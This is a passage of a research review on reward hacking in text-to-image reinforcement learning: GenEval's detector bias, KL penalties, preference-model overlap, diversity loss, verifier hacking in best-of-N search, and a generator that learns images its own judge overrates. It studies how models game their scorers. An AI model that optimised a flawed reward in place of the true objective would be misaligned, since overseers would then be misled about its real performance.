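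Accuracy on position prompts rose from 24% to 99%, which accounts for about 40% of the total gain. Counting rose from 50% to 95% and attribute binding from 52% to 86%. At least some of the gain on position prompts reflects a real ability to place objects. Liu and colleagues also tested the model on T2I-CompBench++, whose objects and relations differ substantially from GenEval's, and its score for two-dimensional spatial relations rose from 0.29 to 0.54. *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (Ma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that T2I-CompBench grades spatial prompts with UniDet, a different detector from GenEval's. Gains on the other T2I-CompBench++ categories were smaller, and the texture score fell by a point.

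The model's counting also improved beyond the two to four objects it was trained on. Its accuracy on five or six objects rose from 13% to 48%, still well below its 95% on two to four.

### DrawBench and the KL penalty

Liu and colleagues used DrawBench, a set of varied prompts unrelated to GenEval's templates, to check for side effects of the GenEval training. They scored the images with five models that were not used in that training. The Aesthetic Score and DeQA rate how an image looks, while ImageReward, PickScore and UnifiedReward estimate human preference.

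| Model | GenEval | Aesthetic | DeQA | ImageReward | PickScore | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.63 | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 | 22.34 | 3.33 |
| Trained with KL penalty | 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 22.37 | 3.51 |
| Trained without KL penalty | 0.95 | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 | 21.16 | 2.94 |

The two trained models get the same GenEval score, but the version without the penalty rates well below the starting model on every other scorer. This shows that a benchmark sharing its scorer with the reward can miss severe damage to a model, and that held-out scorers can detect it.

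Liu and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty does more than stop training early, because with enough steps the penalised model reached the same reward as the unpenalised one and kept its image quality. In language models, Gao and colleagues had found that a penalty only had the same effect as stopping earlier. The results may differ because GenEval's reward doesn't depend on most of what DrawBench's scorers measure, so a penalty can preserve lighting and realism without lowering the reward.

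A third set of runs used PickScore as the reward. Removing the penalty in these runs left every quality metric above its starting value, and ImageReward rose from 0.87 to 1.24. But the images had converged on a single style, and different random seeds produced nearly identical pictures. Liu and colleagues think the metrics did not reflect this because they overlap with PickScore.

### What the preference models have in common

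The models overlap partly because PickScore, HPSv2 and the Aesthetic Score all build on CLIP, which is also GenEval's colour classifier. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduced a preference model with a newer backbone and compared the datasets behind the older models.

| Model | Backbone | Comparisons in its dataset | Source of the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | BLIP | 137,000 | Users of image generators |
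| PickScore | CLIP | 584,000 | Users, who also made the choices |
| HPSv2 | CLIP | 798,000 | COCO Captions, DiffusionDB and similar sources, edited by ChatGPT |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL, 7 billion parameters | 1.17 million | HPSv2's prompts, captions of real photographs, and Midjourney users |

HPSv3 inherits HPSv2's prompts, so their scores are not independent. HPSv2 is also linked to GenEval, because some of its captions and GenEval's object names both come from COCO. Ma, Shui and colleagues do not mention DrawBench among HPSv2's sources, but they give only examples, so the data could still include DrawBench prompts. Anyone who trains with HPSv2 and reports results on DrawBench would need to compare the prompts directly.

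Ma, Shui and colleagues ran all the models on the same four test sets to see how well each one predicts other people's choices between other images. The figures are the percentage of pairs in which a model scores the image people preferred higher, so random guessing would give 50.

| Model | HPSv3 test | HPSv2 test | PickScore test | ImageReward test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, without preference training | 48.6 | 65.1 | 60.8 | 57.1 |
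| Aesthetic Score | 59.9 | 76.8 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| ImageReward | 58.6 | 74.0 | 61.1 | 65.1 |
| PickScore | 65.6 | 79.8 | 70.5 | 61.6 |
| HPSv2 | 65.3 | 83.3 | 63.8 | 65.7 |
| HPSv3 | 76.9 | 85.4 | 72.8 | 66.8 |

PickScore beats HPSv2 by almost seven points on PickScore's own test set but loses to it on HPSv2's test set. HPSv2 slightly outscores ImageReward even on ImageReward's own test set.

The Aesthetic Score does not use the prompt, yet it picks the image people preferred in 76.8% of the pairs in the HPSv2 test, more than ImageReward does. Appearance must have determined most of those choices, or at least correlated with whatever did. Training on such data does little to make a reward model depend closely on the prompt, and a generator trained against that model can easily raise its reward by making pictures prettier.

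Much of HPSv3's lead comes from its backbone. When Ma, Shui and colleagues trained CLIP under the same conditions, it reached only 63.5% on the HPSv3 test, no better than the older models. HPSv3's 72.8% on the PickScore test also calls for some caution, because the HPSv3 paper reports 1.5 million training pairs, more than its own dataset contains. Some pairs probably came from elsewhere, and older collections like PickScore's are a plausible source.

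The value of a held-out check depends on how often the two models make the same mistake, which these accuracies don't measure. PickScore and HPSv2 are each wrong on about 34% of the HPSv3 test, but they could be wrong on exactly the same pairs or on entirely different ones.

### How each kind of reward changes the pictures

Hong and colleagues looked for shared mistakes by training one generator, Janus-Pro-1B, with different rewards and tracking eight scores during training. Three of the scores were the rewards themselves: HPS, a preference model; Grounding DINO, an object detector; and ORM, a multimodal language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt.

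| Reward in training | Scores that rose | Scores that fell | Typical pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | HPS, Aesthetic Score | Object detection, prompt match | Vivid backgrounds, over-saturated colour |
| Grounding DINO or ORM | The reward itself | Preference, aesthetics, DeQA | Plain scenes centred on the objects |
| HPS with Grounding DINO | Both rewards, more moderately | Smaller losses | Still over-saturated |

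The HPS run collapsed soon after step 1,200. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward did not improve steadily, whichever reward the generator was trained on, so it improved mostly on that reward or on closely related measures.

All four configurations also produced malformed objects, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs, and a human body that merges into a bear's head. The test on 202 image pairs, described at the start of the report, helps explain why. Its overall accuracies of 39% to 68% do not separate two different kinds of failure.

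| Scorer | Sound image higher | Tie | Malformed image higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| MANIQA, an image-quality model | 80 | 0 | 122 |

The detector and ORM are usually right when they score the two images differently, but they give both the same score on about seven pairs in ten, because a racket with a bent frame is still a racket. HPS and DeQA always give different scores, but are right only slightly more than half the time. The Aesthetic Score and MANIQA tend to score the malformed image higher.

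This is why combining HPS with Grounding DINO did so little to reduce malformed objects. An ensemble can correct an error only if at least one member reliably penalises it. On most pairs, the detector scores both images equally and HPS's preference is nearly random, so their sum barely penalises a third arm.

Hong and colleagues propose adding such a member. Their ArtifactReward uses the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B to judge whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts, with instructions tuned automatically on about 200 images. It scored the sound image higher on 161 of the 202 pairs. That result would overstate ArtifactReward's accuracy if its tuning images came from the same pairs, but the reward also helped in training. On WISE, a benchmark that rates consistency, realism and aesthetics separately, adding it to HPS raised realism from 0.45 to 0.58 and lowered aesthetics from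 0.61 to 0.55.

The WISE results also complicate the diagnosis of reward hacking, which Hong and colleagues define as getting worse at the true objective. The models trained with the old rewards all scored higher on WISE than the untrained generator, even for realism, which rose from 0.36 to 0.45 in the model trained with HPS alone. Either WISE's grading also fails to detect the damage, or the images improved in some ways while acquiring new faults. The second seems more likely, but only people comparing the images could settle it.

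### How normalisation enlarges tiny differences

In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) attribute part of the problem to GRPO itself. Preference models often give nearly equal scores to images generated from the same prompt, so GRPO divides by a very small standard deviation.

Suppose four pictures of giraffes score 0.301, 0.300, 0.299 and 0.300. Their advantages are 1.4, 0, −1.4 and 0, the same as in the earlier counting example, where the rewards ran from 0.5 to 1. A difference of a thousandth, which may come from slightly richer colour, therefore affects training as much as a difference of one giraffe did in that example. Wang, Li and colleagues call this an illusory advantage. They trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev with HPSv2 as the reward, and the score kept rising while the images became severely over-saturated from about step 160. With UnifiedReward, the images drifted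 towards an unnaturally dark style.

Their remedy, Pref-GRPO, replaces scores with comparisons. A model called UnifiedReward-Think compares every pair of images in a group, and each image's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins:

$$w_i = \frac{\text{comparisons won by image } i}{G-1}$$

In a group of four with a clear ranking, the win rates are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. GRPO then normalises them as before.

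The explanation is incomplete, because normalised win rates are no smaller on average than normalised scores. If a judge always prefers the darker of two almost identical images, the darkest still gets a large advantage. Win rates do limit the influence of an outlier. In a group of eight, one unusual score can produce an advantage of up to 2.6, whereas with win rates the winner of a clear ranking gets about 1.5.

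Wang, Li and colleagues separated the two changes by converting UnifiedReward's ordinary scores into win rates. The table includes this run, along with three scorers not used in any of the training and two prompt-following benchmarks. UniGenBench, their own benchmark, uses Gemini-2.5-Pro as the judge.

| Reward | ImageReward | PickScore | Aesthetic | GenEval | UniGenBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
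| None (FLUX.1-dev) | 1.27 | 22.42 | 6.13 | 62.9 | 61.3 |
| HPSv2 | 1.34 | 22.62 | 6.20 | 59.3 | 58.8 |
| HPSv2 and CLIP | 1.30 | 22.61 | 6.25 | 64.9 | 61.8 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 1.38 | 22.88 | 6.31 | 67.3 | 63.6 |
| UnifiedReward win rates | 1.39 | 22.91 | 6.35 | 68.1 | 64.3 |
| Pref-GRPO | 1.44 | 23.02 | 6.52 | 70.5 | 69.5 |

Converting the scores to win rates visibly reduced the dark style, but it raised the benchmark scores by less than a point. Most of the remaining improvement came with the pairwise judge. Some template overlap contributes to the UniGenBench result, since the same Gemini pipeline generated both the training and test prompts, but the gain on GenEval is almost as large.

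The HPSv2 row shows that held-out scorers can miss a decline in quality. ImageReward, PickScore and the Aesthetic Score all rated the trained model above the original, and a paper that reported only these three would have presented the run as a success on independent metrics. But the model's GenEval and UniGenBench scores both fell by more than two points, and its pictures were garish. The three scorers had not supplied the reward, but they evidently share some of HPSv2's bias toward bright, attractive images.

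### Higher scores with half the variety

A scorer that grades one image at a time cannot detect when a generator keeps making the same image. In *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the loss of diversity. They generated 64 images for each prompt, converted them into vectors with DreamSim, a model of how similar two pictures look to people, and averaged one minus the cosine similarity over all pairs. Identical images would have a diversity of zero.

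A Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium model was trained on GenEval's reward with a method called RAM and a weak KL penalty. In the first 30 steps, its ImageReward score on GenEval's prompts rose from 0.84 to 1.12, while diversity fell from 0.302 to 0.179. ImageReward later climbed to about 1.2, and diversity settled near 0.16, roughly half its original value. On DrawBench, ImageReward also stayed above its starting level, while diversity fell by about a third.

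Flow-GRPO's released GenEval checkpoint shows the same pattern, which qualifies Liu and colleagues' claim that diversity hardly declined. The table compares it with later methods, all starting from the same generator. Speed is relative to Flow-GRPO, and the results in the last three columns are for GenEval's prompts.

| Method | GenEval | Speed | Diversity | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
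| Before training | 0.63 | – | 0.302 | 0.84 | 0.872 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.95 | 1 | 0.155 | 1.22 | 0.883 |
| AWM | 0.95 | 8 | 0.095 | 1.03 | 0.869 |
| DiffusionNFT | 0.96 | 24 | 0.109 | 1.23 | 0.876 |
| DiffusionNFT, several rewards | 0.94 | 2.3 | 0.102 | struck out | struck out |
| RAM, stronger KL penalty | 0.95 | 44 | 0.184 | – | 0.884 |
| DFR with DreamSim | 0.95 | 40 | 0.218 | – | 0.881 |

Later methods reach Flow-GRPO's score far sooner, but none of them keeps the starting model's variety. Some loss is expected and even desirable, because the starting model fails more than a third of GenEval's tests and part of its variety consists of wrong pictures. But losing wrong pictures can't easily explain why variety falls by half, or why it differs so much between RAM and AWM at the same GenEval score.

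Passaro and colleagues' method, DFR, adds a reward for variety. In one version, an image's reward rises with its distance from the other images in its group and its closeness to images from the original model. The version in the table rewards only distance from the rest of the group, measured with DreamSim. A stronger KL penalty alone could not increase diversity as much. RAM became more diverse as the penalty increased, but at the next higher setting, training declined before all runs had reached 0.95.

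DFR's rewards use image encoders, so Passaro and colleagues counted a diversity measure as held out only if neither its encoder nor a close relative of it had supplied part of the reward. DreamSim has one branch based on the encoder DINO and another based on OpenCLIP. The DreamSim version of DFR trained on the DINO branch, so they excluded its DINO results and reported its OpenCLIP results. They also kept the OpenCLIP results for another version that trained on a different CLIP model, arguing that the two models differed in training data and size. That is a judgement call, and a stricter reader might exclude those results too.

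They applied the same rule to the multi-reward DiffusionNFT model, which was trained on GenEval, PickScore and related preference models. They struck out its ImageReward score of 1.48 and its PickScore of 0.931, both the highest in the comparison by a wide margin. The model was among the least varied in the table, with diversity no better than that of the version trained on GenEval alone, but it would have had the best preference scores if those two had been counted.

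Held-out preference scores can still reveal other kinds of damage. For example, AWM's ImageReward score fell from 0.86 to 0.57 on DrawBench, although it had risen on GenEval's prompts. Passaro and colleagues report these scores for every method but do not use them to measure reward hacking.

### Overfitting to the picker

Using a scorer to pick images in a best-of-N search can also inflate results, even without any training. Ma, Tong and colleagues call the resulting overfitting "verifier hacking". They first noticed it on ImageNet, where picking images by a classifier's confidence made each one easier to recognise but made the collection less varied.

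They then searched with FLUX.1-dev on DrawBench's 200 prompts, using as much compute per prompt as generating about 96 images. Gemini-1.5 Flash, which was not used to select images, graded the chosen ones out of 100.

| Picker | Aesthetic | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.3 |
| Aesthetic Score | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.0 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.2 |
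| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.1 |
| Average rank on all three | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.2 |

The diagonal entries show how much each scorer's rating rises when that scorer picks the images, and the other entries show how much it changes when a different scorer picks. Picking by CLIPScore raises ImageReward by 0.25, which is 41% of the 0.61 gain from picking by ImageReward. Picking by the Aesthetic Score achieves only 3% of that 0.61 gain, and it lowers CLIPScore by about a fifth of the gain from picking by CLIPScore. Under the normal model from the theory section, these shares estimate the correlation between two scorers' ratings of images for the same prompt. The estimate for the Aesthetic Score and CLIPScore is slightly negative, at about −0.2 whichever of them is used to pick.

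Averaging the ranks gave the best Gemini grade. That grade is the only held-out result in its row, because the other three scores were used to select the images. A test on Stable Diffusion XL after preference training on Pick-a-Pic has the same problem. Search raised the model's PickScore from 22.5 to 23.5, but PickScore was also used to select images and was itself trained on Pick-a-Pic.

On T2I-CompBench, however, which checks only whether the picture matches the prompt, ImageReward alone beat the ensemble in every category. Picking images by the Aesthetic Score lowered the texture score from 0.63 to 0.58, which explains why including the Aesthetic Score in the ensemble's average did harm.

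Riise, Kaya and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling*, found similar trade-offs with a more efficient search. Their generator, Infinity-2B, builds an image in 13 steps from coarse to fine, so the search can drop poor candidates early and continue from good ones. With 390 images per prompt, selecting by Aesthetic Score raised that score from 6.06 to 7.75, compared with 7.19 for best-of-N. CLIPScore fell from 0.71 to 0.67 with both methods, and ImageReward barely changed.

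Search does less harm than training on the same scorer, because it returns only images that the unchanged generator could have produced. Ma, Tong and colleagues say this is why Gemini's grades rose with all four methods of picking images. Training, however, can move the generator towards images it would almost never have made.

People can see a difference between images chosen by different preference models. Ma, Shui and colleagues used several preference models to choose first among generators and then among successive refinements of an image. The images chosen by PickScore were over-saturated. In a comparison on 100 prompts, people preferred the images chosen by HPSv3 to those chosen by ImageReward 87% of the time.

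### A generator that supplies its own reward

Some recent models both generate images and answer questions about them, so their own answers can be used to train the generator. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* tested this on one such model, Scale-RAE. The reward was how strongly the model answered "yes" when asked whether its internal representation of an image matched the prompt. The part of the model that judged images was frozen in one condition, while in the other it shared weights with the generator and changed as the generator was trained.

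The self-reward rose in both conditions, while scores from a panel of HPSv2, PickScore and ImageReward fell. No reward came from the panel models or the benchmarks.

| Judge | Change on GenEval | Change on DPG-Bench | Judge's accuracy on a fixed test (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | −7.6 points | −3.0 points | 0.81, unchanged |
| Shared weights | −9.4 points | −3.9 points | fell from 0.81 to 0.63 |

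The fixed test consists of good and bad images for the same prompts, chosen before training. A frozen judge's accuracy on this test cannot change, so the losses in the first row come from the generator learning to produce images that the judge overrates. When the judge and generator shared weights, training the generator also damaged the judge as a side effect.

The pictures still looked intact and varied, and they were at least as typical of the original model as its ordinary output, but they strayed from the prompt. For example, a cat faced the viewer instead of the window, and a van replaced a white truck. The preference panel's scores revealed this failure, which a diversity measure would not have detected. In a control run that rewarded the model's confidence in removing noise from its own images, diversity instead fell by about 40% while GenEval scores hardly changed.

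The frozen judge also became less effective as the generator moved away from its starting point, and its rank correlation with the panel fell from 0.76 to 0.18. Retraining the judge on its own labels for new images restored some agreement, but the peak was lower each round, falling from 0.50 to 0.19 over five rounds.

The proposed fix freezes the judge after a short warm-up and has the outside panel score a small share of the images. A model trained this way, with the panel scoring one image in sixteen, did better on both GenEval and DPG-Bench than one trained on the panel's scores for every image. Because the panel's scores are now part of the reward, only the two benchmarks are still held out.

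## Human relabelling of benchmark images

Anyone can see whether a picture shows a brown giraffe and a white stop sign. Human labels like these are slow and expensive to collect, but they are not affected by the errors of a detector or a preference model. Researchers have used them to check both GenEval's scorer and the generator that Flow-GRPO trained on that scorer.

### Benchmark drift

Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, had people regrade GenEval images from eight generators released between 2022 and 2025. Each generator made one image for each of the 553 prompts. Six also made one from a longer, more detailed rewrite of each prompt, because their developers had trained them to work with such text. Three annotators judged each image, giving 23,226 annotations in total, and the researchers used the majority judgement for each image.

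The annotators answered one question about whether the picture matched the prompt and another about whether its objects were well formed. The second question kept badly drawn objects from affecting answers to the first. A picture of two dogs therefore counts as a match for the prompt "two dogs" even if one dog has two faces.

| Generator | GenEval | People | People minus GenEval | GenEval, rewritten prompts | People, rewritten prompts |
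|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | −2.4 | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 | 3.1 | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | 5.4 | 79.2 | 85.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 7.4 | 82.5 | 92.8 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 10.1 | 79.6 | 95.3 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 8.9 | 86.1 | 95.1 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 11.0 | 87.2 | 94.8 |
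| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 17.7 | 82.1 | 96.7 |

GenEval's scores were close to human scores for the two oldest generators but 17.7 points too low for Gemini. Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift, meaning that the scorer stays the same while the images it grades change. Drift also changes the ranking. Gemini scores six points below Qwen-Image on GenEval but slightly above it in the human scores.

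These are differences between totals, so wrongly passed and wrongly failed pictures cancel out. The detector could therefore have misjudged many Stable Diffusion 2.1 pictures even though the difference for that model is small.

The detector was trained on COCO's photographs. Newer generators are trained on more data, some of it synthetic, and their images look less like COCO's, so the detector misses more objects that are clearly visible. Dining tables in COCO usually appear from above, with chairs or people around them. Bagel generated a dining table that looked different, and the detector labelled it a bench. Bagel also generated a toothbrush floating above a bus, as the prompt asked, and the detector labelled the toothbrush a bird. Toothbrushes in COCO tend to be in bathrooms or in someone's hand, while birds are often in the sky.

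*EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) reports signs of the same problem with a 2026 generator, FLUX.2-Klein-9B. Its system checks each picture against the prompt and then edits or redraws it. GenEval failed 227 of the final pictures, but GPT-5.5 classified 190 of those as meeting the prompt, including all 16 failures on two-object prompts. These labels come from another model, and because GPT-5.5 was given only the failures, the audit doesn't estimate how many wrong pictures GenEval passed.

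GenEval thus underrates strong generators. Drift alone cannot explain a score that is too high, but drift does make comparisons with a model trained on GenEval's scorer unfair. Flow-GRPO's model scores 95% on GenEval, about 20 points more than Gemini, although people accepted 93% of Gemini's images. Flow-GRPO's model had learned to produce images that the detector marks as correct, while the detector's mistakes lowered Gemini's score.

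Drift also means that training can raise a model's GenEval score without making any picture more correct. People accepted 77.0% of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large's pictures and GenEval accepted 69.6%. Training that only made correct pictures easier for the detector to recognise could raise the GenEval score by about seven points.

### GenEval 2 and Soft-TIFA

Kamath and colleagues built a replacement, GenEval 2, with 800 prompts that each contain three to ten requirements. "Four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows" has seven. Its scorer, Soft-TIFA, asks the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B one question per requirement and records the probability pᵢ that the model gives to the right answer. It then averages the N probabilities in two ways:

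$$\text{arithmetic mean} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \qquad \text{geometric mean} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{N} p_i\right)^{1/N}$$

For one picture of the bicycles and cows, Qwen3-VL assigned a probability of 0.99 to the right answer on five questions, but less than one in ten million on each of the two questions about counts. The arithmetic mean is 0.71, close to the share of requirements met. The geometric mean is 0.01, because the two tiny factors make the product small. The geometric mean is meant to mirror the human labelling rule that a picture is wrong if any part of it is wrong.

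Measured against human judgments of whole images, Soft-TIFA's geometric mean had an AUC of 0.945. VQAScore, which asks one question about the entire prompt, reached 0.924 with the same vision-language model. Soft-TIFA also remained more reliable on generators newer than that model, perhaps because an unfamiliar style makes simple questions less difficult to answer than complicated ones. Kamath and colleagues expect that it could still drift over a longer period.

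Soft-TIFA ranks pictures well, but its scores overstate the percentage of correct pictures. Its geometric mean was above the human score for all eight generators. For Gemini, it averaged 44.6, while people found 31.0% of the pictures correct. This is partly because the geometric mean can stay high when a picture probably fails one requirement. A picture that certainly meets nine requirements and has a 0.1 probability of meeting the tenth scores 0.79, although a person would probably fail it.

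People may not notice a rise in such a score. On DrawBench, Mun and colleagues raised a similar requirement-by-requirement score from 65.3 to 77.6. They also showed 25 volunteers pairs of pictures made from the same prompts, one by their system and the other by one of four alternatives. The volunteers had no significant preference between their system and the alternatives, on either prompt matching or visual quality. Choosing between two pictures is a less sensitive test than going through a checklist, so some of the rise may still be real.

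### One trained image against the best of sixteen

Neither of these audits includes a model trained on GenEval's reward. Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, studied the public Flow-GRPO checkpoint and asked how many images its base model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, would have to generate to match one image from the trained model.

The test used 398 prompts that were not in the training set. Of these, 258 combine COCO objects in harder ways than GenEval does, such as "a photo of three books and four bottles". The other 140 use everyday objects outside COCO, such as a crown or a sunflower, which GenEval's detector cannot recognise. All of them keep GenEval's sentence patterns, so template overlap remains.

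For each prompt, the original model generated 16 images, and a vision-language model, InternVL3.5-8B, selected the one most likely to match the prompt. Two automatic judges then graded this image and one from the trained model. The detector judge applied GenEval's rules and CLIP colour classifier to objects found by a different detector, OWLv2. The vision-language judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, answered separate questions about objects, counts, colours and positions.

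Bhatnagar settled on the main test before generating any test images. An image counted as correct only if both judges passed it, and on this test best-of-16 was correct on 58.8% of the prompts and the trained model on 68.0%. But the trained model was 9.6 points ahead when scored by the detector judge alone and 2.0 points behind when scored by the vision-language judge alone.

People then judged one best-of-16 picture and one trained-model picture for each of the 398 prompts, without knowing which model had made each picture. They marked each statement in a list, such as "the laptop is green", as true or false, and a picture counted as correct only if every statement was true. A second check repeated this with a new random draw of pictures.

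| Judged by | Best-of-16 correct | Trained model correct | Trained model's lead | Lead in the second check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70.4% | 75.9% | 5.5 points | 6.5 points |
| Detector judge | 59.5% | 70.4% | 10.8 points | 10.3 points |
| Vision-language judge | 77.1% | 76.6% | −0.5 points | −3.5 points |

In the first check, the detector judge showed nearly twice the lead that human labellers found, and the vision-language judge showed none. In a test on FLUX.1-dev, the trained model also led by 8.1 points when a picture had to pass both automatic judges. The vision-language judge on its own again showed no gap, but nobody has labelled those pictures by hand.

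### A large real gain, mostly in positions

A third check measures the effect of the training itself. People judged one image from each model, and images chosen from several samples of the original model. The table gives the percentage of prompts for which people judged the image correct.

| Picture | All 398 prompts | 319 prompts without a position | 79 prompts with a position |
|---|---|---|---|
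| Original model, one picture | 58.0 | 65.8 | 26.6 |
| Original model, automatic judges pick from 8 | 69.8 | 76.2 | 44.3 |
| Original model, automatic judges pick from 32 | 74.4 | 79.9 | 51.9 |
| Original model, a person picks from 8 | 79.1 | 85.9 | 51.9 |
| Trained model, one picture | 79.1 | 75.9 | 92.4 |

Training raised accuracy on these prompts by 21 points when people judged the images, and by 27 points (from 41.2% to 68.0%) when both automatic judges had to pass an image. Bhatnagar did not test the difference between these gains, but they suggest that most of the improvement is real and that the automatic rule inflates it by about a quarter.

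The improvement is largest on position prompts, such as "a photo of a green laptop left of a pink pizza", where accuracy rose from 27% to 92%. Liu and colleagues reported a similar rise, from 24% to 99%, on GenEval's own position task. Given eight of the original model's pictures for each prompt, a person could find a correct one for only about half of these prompts.

The skill seems to carry over to objects that the reward could not grade. In the first check, people judged the trained model correct on 17 of the 19 position prompts with objects outside COCO, and best-of-16 correct on 10.

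Training helped much less when the prompt didn't specify a position. For 76.2% of these prompts, at least one of the original model's first three pictures was correct, about as often as a single picture from the trained model. When a prompt asked for certain numbers of two different objects, people judged best-of-16 correct 36.7% of the time and the trained model 18.3%. The training prompts had specified a number for only one kind of object at a time.

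Bhatnagar also looked for prompts that only one model could solve. With up to 128 attempts each, the trained model solved 20 that the original did not, and the original solved 3 that the trained model did not. The original model solved half of those 20 when given 1,024 attempts. Training therefore mostly made rare successes common, though for some prompts no practical number of attempts would have been enough for the original model.

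These results do not cover reworded prompts. Bhatnagar cites *PromptRL* for the finding that a model trained on GenEval with Flow-GRPO loses accuracy when its prompts are reworded. Human labels can correct for a biased scorer, but the prompts still favour a model trained on the same templates.

### Why the detector favours the trained model

We can use the human labels to measure each judge's errors separately for the two sets of pictures. The figures are from the first check.

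| Judge | Correct pictures passed: trained model | Correct pictures passed: best-of-16 | Wrong pictures passed: trained model | Wrong pictures passed: best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 89.7% | 78.9% | 9.4% | 13.6% |
| Vision-language | 95.0% | 95.0% | 18.8% | 34.7% |

Suppose that both methods were right on exactly 80% of prompts. The detector judge would report

$$0.8 \times 0.897 + 0.2 \times 0.094 \approx 73.6\%$$

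for the trained model and

$$0.8 \times 0.789 + 0.2 \times 0.136 \approx 65.8\%$$

for best-of-16. The trained model would appear to lead by almost eight points even though the two were equally good. The detector judge passes slightly more of the wrong best-of-16 pictures, which narrows the false lead a little, but its failure to recognise correct ones matters much more.

Most of this unequal sensitivity comes from prompts that mention a colour. On those prompts, the detector judge passed 81.8% of the trained model's correct pictures and 60.7% of the correct best-of-16 pictures. On the other prompts, the difference was only about five percentage points. Detectors find larger objects more easily, but the trained model's objects are smaller on average, so its advantage does not come from drawing larger objects.

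The CLIP colour classifier is a likely source of the bias, since it is also part of the training reward. Bhatnagar replaced it with SigLIP, a classifier trained elsewhere. On colour prompts, the difference in sensitivity fell from 22.8 to 20.6 points in the first check and from 23.1 to 12.6 in the second. The shared classifier therefore explains only part of the bias. The trained model may have learned to draw colours that are easy to identify for any program that crops out an object and names its colour, though nobody has tested this directly.

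The bias is stronger in the reward itself. On the 258 prompts with COCO objects, the GenEval reward code used in training passed 85.6% of the trained model's correct pictures but only 61.8% of the correct best-of-16 pictures. It gave the trained model a lead of 16.7 points, compared with 10.9 under GenEval's official code and 5.8 under human labels.

One difference between the two programs is a bug in the training version, which passes each picture to the detector with its red and blue channels swapped. On GenEval's own prompts, fixing this raises the original model's score from 0.651 to 0.680, but the trained model's only from 0.933 to 0.935. The measured gain is therefore about three points smaller when the official code scores the same pictures.

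### Why the vision-language judge favours best-of-16

The vision-language judge accepts correct images from best-of-16 and the trained model equally often, but it also accepts 34.7% of the incorrect best-of-16 images, compared with 18.8% of the trained model's incorrect images. If both methods were right 80% of the time, the judge would score best-of-16 at 82.9% and the trained model at 79.8%.

A vision-language model chooses each best-of-16 picture over 15 others. When the chosen picture is wrong, the mistake is often one that such models miss, which is the selection effect from the theory section. A similar judge then misses it too. The trained model's wrong pictures have not gone through this selection, so the judge detects more of them.

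The picker and the judge both contain a Qwen3 language model, but this does not fully explain their shared mistakes. Idefics3-8B, a judge from another developer with a Llama language model, passed 32.2% of the wrong best-of-16 pictures and 17.7% of the trained model's wrong ones. A Qwen judge four times as large gave similar results. Making the original judge stricter also made little difference. In the second check, raising its threshold from 0.5 to 0.82 lowered the share of wrong best-of-16 pictures it passed only from 40.9% to 40.0%.

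A judge's accuracy on ordinary pictures is thus a poor guide to its accuracy on selected ones. Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026) had the same problem in *Calibrate What You SHIP* when they set a threshold for releasing pictures to users. They searched over 16 candidates for each GenEval 2 prompt. When they set the threshold on individual candidates, an independent judge measured an error rate of 31.0% among released pictures. Setting the threshold on the pictures that the search released reduced the error rate to 16.2%.

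Judges can also distort comparisons between two ordinary generators. *Verifier Choice is a Benchmark Design Variable* (2026) examines automatic judges on counting prompts and argues that the judge and how it is used should count as part of the benchmark. According to Bhatnagar, every judge in that study understated the difference people saw between two generators, and some reversed it.

Requiring both a detector and a vision-language model to pass a picture is only a partial remedy. In Bhatnagar's first check, this rule passed few wrong pictures from either source, but it passed more of the trained model's correct pictures (87.4%) than of the correct best-of-16 ones (77.9%). The trained model's resulting lead of 10.1 points was almost as exaggerated as its lead under the detector alone. Bhatnagar recommends a judge of a different type from both the reward and the picker, or having people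 check the selected pictures.

### How far to trust the human labels

The human results are less precise than they appear in the tables. The 5.5-point lead in the first check has a 95% interval from 0.8 to 10.3 points. People gave the two pictures different verdicts on only 96 prompts, and they favoured the trained model on 59 of those. An earlier comparison on 80 prompts found a lead of 1.3 points, with an interval from −6.3 to 8.8, which is too wide to be of much use. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many prompts.

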